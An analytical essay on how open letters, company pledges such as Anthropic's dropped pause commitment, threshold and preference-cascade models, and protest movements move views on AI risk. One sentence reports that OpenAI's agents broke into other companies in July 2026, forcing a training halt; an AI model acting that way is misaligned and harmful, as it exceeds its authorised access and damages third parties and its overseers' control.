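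The statement doesn't mention extinction, so people could sign it because they distrusted one company, without fearing for humanity. Pinker, a psychologist who has long dismissed predictions of AI catastrophe, signed without having to change his mind. None of the 92 people displayed on the statement's website lists a leading lab as their current employer. A coalition this broad shows that a company has many kinds of critics, but it is weak evidence of how many of them fear superintelligence.

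Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The timing ensured that the statement got attention, but it did not obviously affect the sale. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the most any company had raised by going public. The statement may have discouraged a few investors and may yet influence regulators or job applicants, but nobody has measured either effect.

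### Documented effects and claimed ones

The easiest effect of a statement to document is that a politician noticed it. The day after the 2023 extinction statement, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded on Twitter that the government was looking at the issue "very carefully". That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. Both leaders were publicly addressing a warning that had once been limited to a small online circle.

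It is much harder to show that the statement caused the policies that followed, such as President Biden's executive order and the summit at Bletchley Park. Sunak had discussed existential risk with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out. The release of ChatGPT, Hinton's resignation and lobbying by the companies may also have mattered. The statement could have made it easier for officials to do what they already had in mind.

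The pause letter failed at its stated purpose, since labs continued training larger models. It may still have started a wider public debate and made the later statement seem moderate. But both appeared during a surge of interest in chatbots in the spring of 2023, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

Funding is easier to trace than a public statement's other effects. After the 2015 letter, the Future of Life Institute used part of Musk's $10 million to fund 37 research projects. But Musk might have paid for the research without the letter, because he had attended the Puerto Rico meeting that produced it and had been warning about AI for months.

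Politicians can also use a statement to support proposals it does not make. Gottheimer, for example, endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" while calling for mandatory rules. His endorsement was a lawmaker's response to the statement, but it did not itself change the law.

Opponents can organise letters as well. Willison (2026) describes another letter from the same summer that defended open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign it, but published its own position on the dangers of powerful models in the hands of authoritarian governments or criminals. An official who received both letters would have learned that informed people disagreed about what to do, but she could not have determined who was right by counting signatures.

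### When later signatures add no evidence

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that many people can make the same choice based on very little evidence. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later choices add no information.

In a simple model, researchers decide one after another whether to sign a statement that AI is dangerous. Before anyone studies the question, the statement is equally likely to be true or false. Each researcher studies it alone and reaches the right conclusion two times in three. They can also see what everyone before them decided. If the evidence from their own study and the earlier decisions is evenly balanced, they follow their own conclusion.

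The first two researchers conclude that AI is dangerous, and both sign. Each conclusion doubles the odds that the statement is true, so the odds rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The third researcher's own work suggests that AI is safe, which halves the odds to 2 to 1. Danger is still more likely, so she signs anyway.

The third researcher would have signed whatever her own work suggested, so her signature adds no evidence. The fourth researcher can work this out and faces the same odds of 4 to 1, so he signs too. After a thousand signatures, the odds are still 4 to 1. If ten researchers had reached the same conclusion independently, the odds would have been 1,024 to 1.

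If AI is safe, there is a one in nine chance that the first two researchers both get it wrong and start a cascade of signatures. The chance that such a cascade eventually starts is one in five.

A cascade can break when someone has much better evidence. Suppose the next researcher's conclusions are right nine times in ten, and she concludes that AI is safe. The odds that it is dangerous fall from 4:1 to 4:9, so she refuses to sign. In the model, everybody sees her refusal and can learn from it.

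Readers of an open letter don't see how many people refused to sign it. If researchers judge independently whether AI is dangerous, are right two times in three, and sign when they think it is, an organiser could collect 1,000 signatures by asking 1,500 people when AI is dangerous, or 3,000 when it is safe. Readers therefore learn little from the number of signatures unless they also know how many people the organiser asked.

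But the model applies only to people who sign because they think earlier signers know something. Someone who has feared AI for years and signs once signing feels safe is revealing an opinion she already held, though the published list doesn't distinguish her from people who followed earlier signers. Readers can learn something from her signature about how common the fear is, even if they learn nothing new about AI.

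In 2025, LessWrong users argued about what a public statement changes when one of them posted a statement of support for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He believed that most of the community already agreed with the book's central claim, and he wanted everyone to know that it did. He cited the 2023 extinction statement as a model because it had shown people that leading academics and executives took the danger seriously. He would have accepted a count of supporters without their names.

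Another user replied that the 2023 statement had worked because the public cared what its signers thought, whereas only LessWrong users cared what LessWrong users thought. A statement of support would therefore mainly influence other members. Some would sign because others had, which would persuade more to sign and push the community towards groupthink. The user thought a runaway effect was unlikely but expected the statement to cause at least some groupthink.

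The supporter rejected the claim that outsiders didn't care. He said that even if it were true, about half of his case would still hold, because members benefit from knowing what the others think. On Twitter he accused the community of pulling down anyone who tried to make a majority opinion visible. The critic answered that he had nothing against members knowing each other's views and filled in the LessWrong survey every year. He disliked using a post to ask for support instead of to find out what people believed.

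They then nearly agreed on a solution. The critic said he would welcome a post that listed direct quotations from the book and let readers agree, disagree or give a probability for each. The supporter thought that if readers did agree, the results would be an even stronger signal of it, and he wondered whether the votes should be anonymous.

Hiding the results until voting closed would prevent a cascade, which anonymity alone would not do if members could watch the total grow as they voted. Publishing the totals afterwards would give the supporter his mutual knowledge, and the critic would have less reason to fear groupthink because nobody could have copied the others. The method would be less useful to members who wanted to know which of their friends agreed with them.

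### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models if their abilities outgrew its safeguards. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The promise, unlike a signature on an open letter, was about the company's own future behaviour, so it is a better test of whether public promises constrain the companies that make them.

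Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was in effect always a conditional commitment, though many people thought it was unconditional. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover a competitor that was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards.

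Some Anthropic employees had encouraged the belief that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them as Odysseus was bound to the mast to resist the Sirens. Hubinger later said he had meant that the policy drew clear lines, not that the company would never move them.

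Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but without proof that it was dangerous, it was hard to persuade governments or competitors to act. Governments had been slow, and one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

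Karnofsky adds that the promise had begun to distort the company's judgment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed certain lines, it might have to pause, perhaps for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He had pushed for the change, so he had reason to emphasise the old policy's faults. But one would expect such pressure when a company sets its own test and faces serious consequences for failing it.

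Before that point, the policy did lead Anthropic to build filters that stop people from using its models to help make chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made these filters as robust without something like the policy. The work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and the policy made it common knowledge inside the company that leadership wanted it done. When someone proposed weakening the protections, colleagues pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

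This evidence comes from the company, but it is consistent with the research on pledges. Public promises can help people do an achievable task they might otherwise neglect. Promises seem much less effective when keeping them would mean giving up a lead worth billions of dollars, and when the company that made them can rewrite them.

Williams and Freund were unhappy with Anthropic's policy change but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred that it admit this rather than make a promise it would not keep. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk. However, they acknowledge that a pause would have been a credible warning. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model would attract far less attention.

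Even some of the harshest critics did not want Anthropic to keep the old promise. Habryka considered it unworkable and said the company should never have published it. He and Mowshowitz still wanted to hold Anthropic responsible, because its assurances had made it more acceptable for people worried about AI to work there. These views are consistent, since abandoning a bad promise can be right even if it gives others reason to trust the next one less. Heidy Khlaaf had a different objection. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says Anthropic's policy had from the start focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms.

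The reversal could also affect other companies, because eleven adopted similar policies after Anthropic published its own. Williams and Freund worry that some will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

No pledge has led to a pause in AI training, but events can force one. OpenAI halted its model training after its agents broke into other companies in July 2026. Sam Altman said the breach had forced the halt, Axios reported.

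Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July. Laws in California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, but the developers still decide most of what the plans contain.

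## At what point does a minority position tip over into a majority one?

No known percentage turns a minority view into a majority one. In one laboratory game, about a quarter of the players were enough to overturn a convention, but in another experiment, a minority of a third changed hardly any of the others' answers. The outcome depends on how many others each person wants to see act first, and on who would lose from the change.

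A view can also become dominant in two ways. People who already hold it may start saying so, or people who don't may change their minds. The first can happen within days, because nobody has to be persuaded.

### One hundred people in a square

A threshold is the number or share of others who must act or speak before a given person will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. One will riot alone, so that person's threshold is 0. Another will join once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to 99. When the first person breaks a window, the second joins in, then the third, until all 100 are rioting.

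Now suppose someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1. The person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming the first riot on a crowd of radicals and the second on a lone "demented troublemaker", although the two crowds are almost identical.

A group's actions are therefore a poor guide to what its members think. The staff of two AI labs could have almost exactly the same worries, yet nearly everyone at one lab might sign a letter while only one person at the other does. A reporter might then wrongly conclude that the second lab's staff weren't worried.

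A low threshold doesn't necessarily mean strong feelings either. Granovetter defines a threshold as the point at which the benefits of acting start to outweigh the drawbacks. Teachers without tenure probably wait for more colleagues to strike before joining than equally angry teachers with tenure do. People can also have low thresholds for things they would rather not do. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't particularly want to break the law. They couldn't admit this without losing status, so they joined in once others had started.

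### Why the average threshold can mislead

In Granovetter's equation for this process, F(x) is the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. If a share r of the group has acted by one round, a share F(r) will have acted by the next. The process stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already acted.

He then tried a more natural mix of thresholds, a bell curve with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. The result depended on the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds were spread around that average. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. The equation gives the following shares for standard deviations of 12 and 13.

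| Round | Share rioting, standard deviation 12 | Share rioting, standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 4 | 3% | 7% |
| 7 | 4% | 12% |
| 9 | 4% | 23% |
| 10 | 4% | 45% |
| 11 | 4% | 94% |

The average person in both crowds wants to see 25 others go first. The second crowd just has slightly more people who need very little encouragement, and they bring in enough others to keep the process going. Someone watching the second crowd in round 7 would have seen a slow rise to 12% and might reasonably have expected it to level off.

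As Macy and Evtushenko put it, Granovetter shifted attention from the average level of interest in collective behaviour to how that interest is distributed. Opinion polls about AI report how many people are worried, but not how many of them would speak first, second, or only after half their colleagues had.

Chance matters too. Suppose a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of these crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14% would contain one such person but nobody willing to join a lone rioter. About half of the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, even though the spread of thresholds in the city stayed the same. By the same reasoning, an open letter that attracts few signatures is weak evidence that a similar letter would fail next month.

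People also care who is acting. Suppose someone will join a riot only if at least half the crowd is rioting, and 48 of 100 people are. If he counts everyone equally, he stays out. But if he has 20 friends there, 15 of whom are rioting, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, he in effect counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Friends can also hold people back in the same way. When Granovetter's team added friendships to computer simulations of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter.

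### Kuran's account of hidden opposition

Granovetter did not try to explain why people have the thresholds they do, but the economist Timur Kuran derived them from preference falsification. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would reveal in a secret ballot, from their public preference, which they tell everyone else. In his model, people choose a public preference by weighing the rewards and punishments it brings against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. They ignore the benefits of a change of government because one ordinary person's support barely affects whether it happens.

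Some invented numbers show how this produces thresholds. Suppose that when nobody opposes the government, supporting it gives a person 8 points more standing than opposing it, and that this advantage shrinks by 2 points for every 10% of the population that joins the opposition.

- Anna hates the government, and pretending to support it costs her 3 points of self-respect. She joins the opposition once it passes 25%.
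- Ben mildly dislikes the government, so pretending costs him only 1 point. He waits until the opposition passes 35%.
- Clara sincerely supports the government, and pretending to oppose it would cost her 3 points. She holds out until the opposition passes 55%, when supporting the government has become more dangerous than opposing it.

Anna and Ben are part of a preference cascade, in which people rapidly reveal views they had hidden, each made bolder by those before. In an information cascade, by contrast, people ignore their own evidence and copy others. Clara has started to falsify her preference just as Anna and Ben stopped falsifying theirs. A crowd that seems unanimous after a revolution can therefore include many people who privately regret it. Kuran suggests this is one reason revolutionary governments so often persecute their own supporters, since the leaders can't tell who is sincere.

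Kuran also proposed measuring how close a society is to such a change by taking the size of the possible shift and subtracting the initial push needed to start it. Three of his examples begin with no open opposition.

| Open opposition now | Expected opposition needed to start a cascade | Opposition afterwards | "Revolutionary potential" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No amount is enough | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | More than 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
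| 0% | More than 20% | 100% | 0.8 |

None of these societies has any visible dissidents. In the third, a rumour that a quarter of the population opposed the government would be enough to bring it down, even if the rumour were false when it started, but in the first the same rumour would die out.

In this model, even if everyone becomes angrier, no revolution starts while nobody is willing to protest first. A government can put itself at greater risk by easing repression, because speaking out becomes less dangerous. Kuran points out that the Shah of Iran allowed the press more freedom shortly before he lost power.

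### The surprise of 1989

Kuran developed the theory to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise almost everyone at the time. Weeks before the Tsar fell in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would not live to see the great upheaval in Russia. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled Iran, a CIA study found the country stable and the Shah's position secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah would fall, and in December 1978 his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

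Months after Kuran published his theory, the communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed one after another. He applied the theory to these collapses in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that the governments had looked invincible because people hid their dislike of them. The Czech dissident Václav Havel had described such a person in 1979, a greengrocer who displays the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" among his onions and carrots. The greengrocer doesn't care about the workers of the world and wants to be left alone, but his sign helps convince his neighbours that they should display one too.

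Governments made it even harder to see what people privately thought. Czechoslovakia had official pollsters, but their bulletin carried a reminder to researchers that it was not for the public, "which means not even for your friends and acquaintances".

At Kuran's request, Noelle-Neumann's institute asked East Germans in early 1990 whether they had expected such a revolution a year before. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise, even though people usually exaggerate how well they foresaw events. Among West Germans, 7% thought in 1983 that a united Germany would emerge in the foreseeable future, and only 23% thought so in 1989, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*.

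Havel himself was surprised. He told the US Congress in February 1990 that when police arrested him the previous October, he didn't know whether he would be held for two days or two years. In the speech, which *The Soviet Union’s flag came down for the last time today 1991* reproduces, he recalled thinking that the first mention of his becoming president was a joke. Parliament elected him unanimously before the end of December 1989. Many of the votes came from communists, much like Clara's support for the opposition.

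### Dominoes or umbrellas

The order of events in 1989 fits a cascade. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* describes marches in Hungary that spring, an election victory for the Polish opposition in the summer, and a student demonstration in Prague little more than a week after the Berlin Wall opened in November. Each success showed people in the next country that protest could work. According to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, no group organised the thousands of people who gathered in the East German city of Leipzig on 9 October.

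A shared cause could also explain the events of 1989. Granovetter borrowed an example from the sociologist Max Weber, who observed that people who open their umbrellas at the same time are usually reacting to the rain, not to each other. All these countries faced the same change, since Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet tanks would no longer rescue their governments. *Demise of the Soviet Bloc* attributes the events partly to this change in Soviet policy, partly to the courage of people in Eastern Europe, and partly to communist leaders who lost the will to resist. The Soviet change fits Kuran's theory if it lowered everyone's threshold, but then Soviet policy explains much of what happened.

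Some people had also changed their minds. An East German youth institute ran surveys, which it kept out of the newspapers, that recorded a sharp fall in young people's attachment to the state in the late 1980s. If young people were losing faith in communism then, preference falsification can't explain all of their earlier silence.

The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp raises a different difficulty. He interprets surveys from 1990 as showing that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. Kuran's model excludes such optimism as a motive, because it assumes that people disregard their own effect on the outcome. However, Opp's respondents answered after they had won, and may have remembered more confidence than they had felt. Kuran's evidence has a similar weakness. He expects people to claim after a revolution that they had always opposed the old government, so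 their accounts of secret opposition are hard to trust.

The same ambiguity applies to statements about AI risk. When researchers voiced fears of extinction within days of one another in September 2026, they may have been encouraging each other, reacting to the same news, or both.

### Blue slides and green answers

In a preference cascade, people reveal opinions they already have. The psychologist Serge Moscovici studied whether a minority could change what people think. In *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task* (1969), he, Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux showed groups of six women 36 blue slides of varying brightness. The women named each slide's colour aloud. Two of the six were working for the experimenters and called every slide green.

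The other four called the slides green in 8.4% of their answers, compared with 0.25% among people who took the test without the two actors. About a third of them said green at least once. In groups where the actors said green for only 24 of the 36 slides, the others said green in just 1.25% of their answers. Moscovici concluded that a minority gains influence by being consistent, because others take its persistence as a sign of conviction.

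In a second version, participants later sorted ambiguous blue-green discs on their own. Those who had heard the consistent minority called more discs green than a comparison group did, and the shift was larger among those who had not said "green" aloud. A minority may therefore change how people see something before they are willing to say so.

Moscovici's minority made up a third of each group but changed fewer than 10% of the answers. In Deutsch and Gerard's study, students went along with a unanimous but wrong majority about 30% of the time. Consistency helps a minority, but not nearly enough to make up for being outnumbered. Moscovici's minority was also plainly wrong, and a minority with a good argument might do better.

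Yudkowsky, who has repeated the same warning for decades, fits Moscovici's description of a consistent minority, but so do many people who never convinced anyone.

### The 25% experiment

The figure most often quoted as a tipping point comes from *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), by Damon Centola and colleagues. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired players at random, showed both the same photograph of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. Players earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their partner's answer, but after a number of rounds each group had settled on one name.

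The researchers then introduced committed players, who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. They made up about 15% to 35% of each group. The old name survived in the five groups where they made up less than 25%, but in the five where they made up 25% or more, most or all of the other players adopted the new name.

A committed quarter of the players can win over the rest because players remember only some of their recent partners, and a few will happen to meet several committed players in a row. Suppose each player uses whichever name was more common among their last five partners. With a committed minority of 25%, about 10% of the other players will by chance have heard the new name from at least three of the five. With a minority of 15%, fewer than 3% will have. Players who switch then expose others to the new name, so a larger group of early converts can start a chain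 reaction.

The 25% tipping point isn't a constant of human behaviour, because it depends on how much people remember. By the same arithmetic, if players went by their last twelve partners instead of five, only about 1.4% would have heard the new name from most of those partners, and a minority of 25% would find it much harder to get started. Centola and colleagues' model also puts the tipping point higher when players have longer memories. People who have spent ten years hearing that fear of AI is silly presumably have long memories too, so it may take a minority larger than 25% to change their minds.

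Ten groups are also too few to locate a tipping point exactly. The results are good evidence that a sudden change can happen as a committed minority grows, and weaker evidence that it happens at 25%.

### How a group can stay stuck

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler, 2021) examines the opposite problem, in which a group keeps a convention that most of its members have come to dislike. Groups of 20 repeatedly chose between two options, and a computer paired people at random and penalised them if their choices differed. At first they did better with one option, but the experimenters gradually changed the payments so that a growing number would have preferred the other.

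Suppose everyone would now earn 2 points more from the new option but lose 5 points for a mismatch. The first person to switch would lose 3 points overall, so nobody wants to go first. Switching is worthwhile only once more than 30% of the others have switched. If the penalty for a mismatch is 10 points, that threshold rises to 40%. If it is less than 2, people can switch without waiting for anyone.

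Many groups kept the old option long after it had become the worse one. This often happened even when participants could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Measures that gave people a shared understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups switch. The first people to switch tended to be more comfortable with risk and to dislike conformity.

The result helps explain how a lab could remain silent about extinction even if most of its employees wanted to discuss it. It also suggests that people who complain about pressure to conform may be putting some of that pressure on others.

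In 96% of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old convention. But the experimenters had chosen the payments and penalties, so they had a very good idea of everyone's threshold in advance.

### From names to dangers

In Centola's game, a name for a stranger's face was right if the other players used it. Players had no other evidence, and nobody lost money once the whole group had switched. But the danger of AI does not depend on how many people believe in it. A computer scientist with a good reason to think AI is controllable does not have to change her mind because a quarter of her colleagues disagree. A new incident may also alarm someone who has never met a worried researcher.

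Centola's committed players also faced no committed opponents. If another quarter of the group had insisted on the old name, the new one could never have passed 75%. People who warn about AI face companies that could lose billions of dollars and political networks that spend heavily on elections.

A quarter of the population is not enough by itself, since 27% of voters in The Argument's poll expected extinction and theirs is still a minority view. Most of them left AI out of their top two issues, so they are unlike Centola's committed players, who used the new name with every partner they met. Committed people also tend to spend time with each other, whereas the game spread them evenly among everyone else.

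The experiments are more useful for predicting what people feel able to say. Whether a researcher can mention extinction at a conference without embarrassment is largely a convention that depends on what other researchers do. A persistent minority could change that convention at one lab or in one field without convincing anybody that the danger is real. Kuran's theory has a similar limit. Newspapers report polls on the American public's fear of AI every month, so it is not hidden as Czechoslovak opinion was. Opinion inside the labs is much harder for outsiders to see, so a preference cascade is more plausible there.

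### Why nobody can see a threshold in advance

A person's threshold describes what they would do in circumstances that may never arise. Researchers can ask people how many colleagues would have to speak before they did, but the answers would be as hypothetical as those to Noelle-Neumann's train question. Granovetter also stressed that a person's threshold can change from one riot to the next. Similarly, an engineer who signed a mild letter after ten colleagues had signed might wait for a hundred before signing a call for a ban.

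The order in which people acted doesn't reliably show how many others each of them was waiting for. The 500th person to sign a letter may have waited for 499 others to sign first, but she may also have been on holiday when the letter appeared, or not have received it until later.

Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier to use this method for prediction. Dozier studied the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages between 1964 and 1973, using records of the month in which each woman first adopted it. He used 18 villages to estimate how women's thresholds related to their other characteristics, then tried to predict adoption in the other five. The method did far better than ordinary statistics that ignored thresholds when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, with many predictions almost perfect, but it did worse when they explained less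 than half. Granovetter warns that some of the characteristics must have been measured after the women had made their choices, which would have made the method look better than it was.

No comparable data exist for AI researchers. Even good estimates might not be enough, because in a crowd like Granovetter's, a small error about a few people can change the prediction from 100 rioters to one.

Kuran (1995) concluded in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* that revolutions will go on surprising people. After protests spread from Tunisia across the Arab world in early 2011, Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* argued that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression keeps people from expressing their political preferences. The events of 2011 fit the theory, but the theory is hard to disprove because it predicts surprises without saying where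 or when. It also offers no way to tell, from silence alone, whether a group is close to a cascade or simply content.

For the same reasons, no fixed percentage applies to AI risk. A campaigner who says the cause needs 25% would have to specify which group the 25% refers to and what those people must do. Kuran's model weights people differently because a lieutenant in the capital matters more to a government's survival than a peasant in a remote village. Similarly, a dozen senior researchers at one lab could matter more than thousands of poll respondents. The 3.5% rule for protest movements counts participants in mass campaigns, so, like Centola's figure, it does not measure opinion.

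Conditional commitments are the best available way to measure thresholds before people act. Each researcher tells an organiser the minimum number of names they require before signing a letter. That number is the researcher's threshold, and it is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the researcher's own name may be published as a result. But it applies only to that letter, and researchers may change it in response to news about AI.

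## How have social movements made fringe positions mainstream?

Threshold models start with a crowd that has already gathered, but a social movement has to gather one and hold it together for years while most people ignore it. British abolitionists needed twenty years to end the slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery. American support for same-sex marriage rose from about a quarter to a majority in fifteen years. Concern about climate change became mainstream and then became partisan in the United States. Groups protesting against AI are tiny by comparison, and people who worry about AI disagree about whether a mass movement would help.

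### What a movement needs

In the 1970s John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that whether a grievance leads to a movement usually depends on resources, such as money, staff and networks of people who already know each other. Sociologists had explained protest mainly by how angry people were, but McCarthy and Zald objected that grievances are common and most never produce a movement.

AI campaigners have little money. *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), a report from the research group Social Change Lab, estimates that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. Most AI funding pays for things like chips and data centres, so almost any campaign's budget would be small by comparison. But the report also found that these groups are few, concentrated in rich countries, and split between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction.

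Even a well-funded movement can fail if nobody in power has a reason to listen. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes research on American environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements, which found that protest rarely changed policy unless public opinion was already favourable and the movement had political allies. Rising public concern also brings people into movements, so it can be a cause of their growth as well as a result.

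Movements also have to tell people what is wrong, what would fix it and why they should join in. Sociologists call this framing. People who fear AI agree more on what is wrong than on what would fix it. Some want a treaty, some want a pause, and others would settle for better safety reports.

The sociologist Charles Tilly thought that a movement gains influence by showing that its members are worthy, united, numerous and committed. AI protesters have shown commitment. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a British astrophysics student who put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) describes a German activist who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics. The question in its headline is why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets.

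Organisations that are ready to use an event can bring more people into their movement. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany, which had a large anti-nuclear movement, permanently shut eight reactors within months, while France kept its reactors running. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Rehman helped PauseAI organise an emergency protest.

Campaigners sometimes overstate an event's influence on policy. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a writer from Social Change Lab says that activists used the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom facial recognition software had misidentified, to force cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before police arrested him.

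### The 3.5% rule

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak.

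With more data, Chenoweth found two uprisings that involved more than 3.5% of the population and still failed. A 1962 revolt in Brunei involved about 4%, and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011 involved more than 6%. Most successful non-violent campaigns never reached 3.5%.

In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people. The campaigns in the data aimed to remove a government, which is different from getting one to pass a law. About a million people marched through London against the Iraq war in February 2003, and Britain joined the invasion a month later. A campaign that can get 3.5% of the population to protest probably already has majority support, so its size may be a sign that it is winning rather than the reason.

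### Help and harm from the radical flank

A radical flank is the more confrontational part of a movement. It can make moderates look reasonable, or make everyone in the movement look dangerous.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments, published in 2022, to test whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. The 2,772 participants read about a moderate group campaigning on animal welfare or climate change, and about a second group in the same movement. When the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, participants identified more with the moderate group and supported it more. Radical demands without radical tactics had no such effect. The description of the moderate group never changed, so it gained only by contrast. However, Feinberg and Willer had found in earlier work that extreme tactics reduce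 support for the people who use them.

Social Change Lab surveyed British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a group that opposed new oil and gas projects, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the protest caused the added support. Berglund and colleagues describe the support from real events for the theory that radical groups help moderate ones as very small.

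Social Change Lab also studied Insulate Britain, which began blocking major roads in September 2021 to demand that the government insulate all social housing by 2025 and all homes by 2030. University of Bristol's *Insulate Britain* notes that a small group of activists got these demands printed in national newspapers. In February 2022, the group announced that it had failed, according to The Earthbound Report's *What can we learn from Insulate Britain?* (2022). Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Social Change Lab nevertheless credits the unpopular protests with massively raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups gained traction and policy changed.

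Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* concludes that disruptive protest works, citing Labour's decision to add insulation to its platform in April 2022 and the Conservative government's £1 billion scheme that November. The fund gives money to disruptive climate groups, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Other events could also explain the later spending on insulation. In October 2021, a month after the protests began, the government published a strategy that included insulation, but it had already been working on the strategy for two years, according to The Independent's *Could the policing bill stifle Insulate Britain and other disruptive climate protests?* Then Russia invaded Ukraine and energy bills soared. CAST's *Labour's Warm Homes Plan* reports an official estimate that energy support after the invasion cost the public £42 billion,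 which would have made insulation attractive to any finance minister. The protests probably put the issue in the news, but nobody can say how much of the later spending they caused.

Just Stop Oil's main demand was an end to new oil and gas licences. Berglund and colleagues found that press articles mentioning such licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of the group. At the peaks of that coverage, though, newspapers wrote about the protesters rather than the licences. In a small survey of 250 people that July, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

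Support for a ban on new licences fell that summer, mostly among Conservative voters, but had recovered by February 2025. So few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted that the researchers think the government's arguments about Russia and energy security caused the fall. They conclude that the group neither won people over nor turned them against climate policy. Five of its members received prison sentences of four to five years, and ministers cited the group to justify tougher protest laws.

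*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* also found weak effects on British people who read a single news article. The researchers don't know whether these small effects add up over time or fade.

Attention helps a cause most when people already support it but rarely think about it. Home insulation was one such cause, and AI risk is arguably another, since many Americans say they fear extinction but few vote on it. But people could learn an AI group's name from a road blockade without learning what the group wants.

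### Abolition

In May 1787 twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to abolish the slave trade, which shipowners, ports and sugar planters depended on. They decided to leave slavery itself for later, because Parliament seemed far less likely to interfere with the planters' property than to ban the trade.

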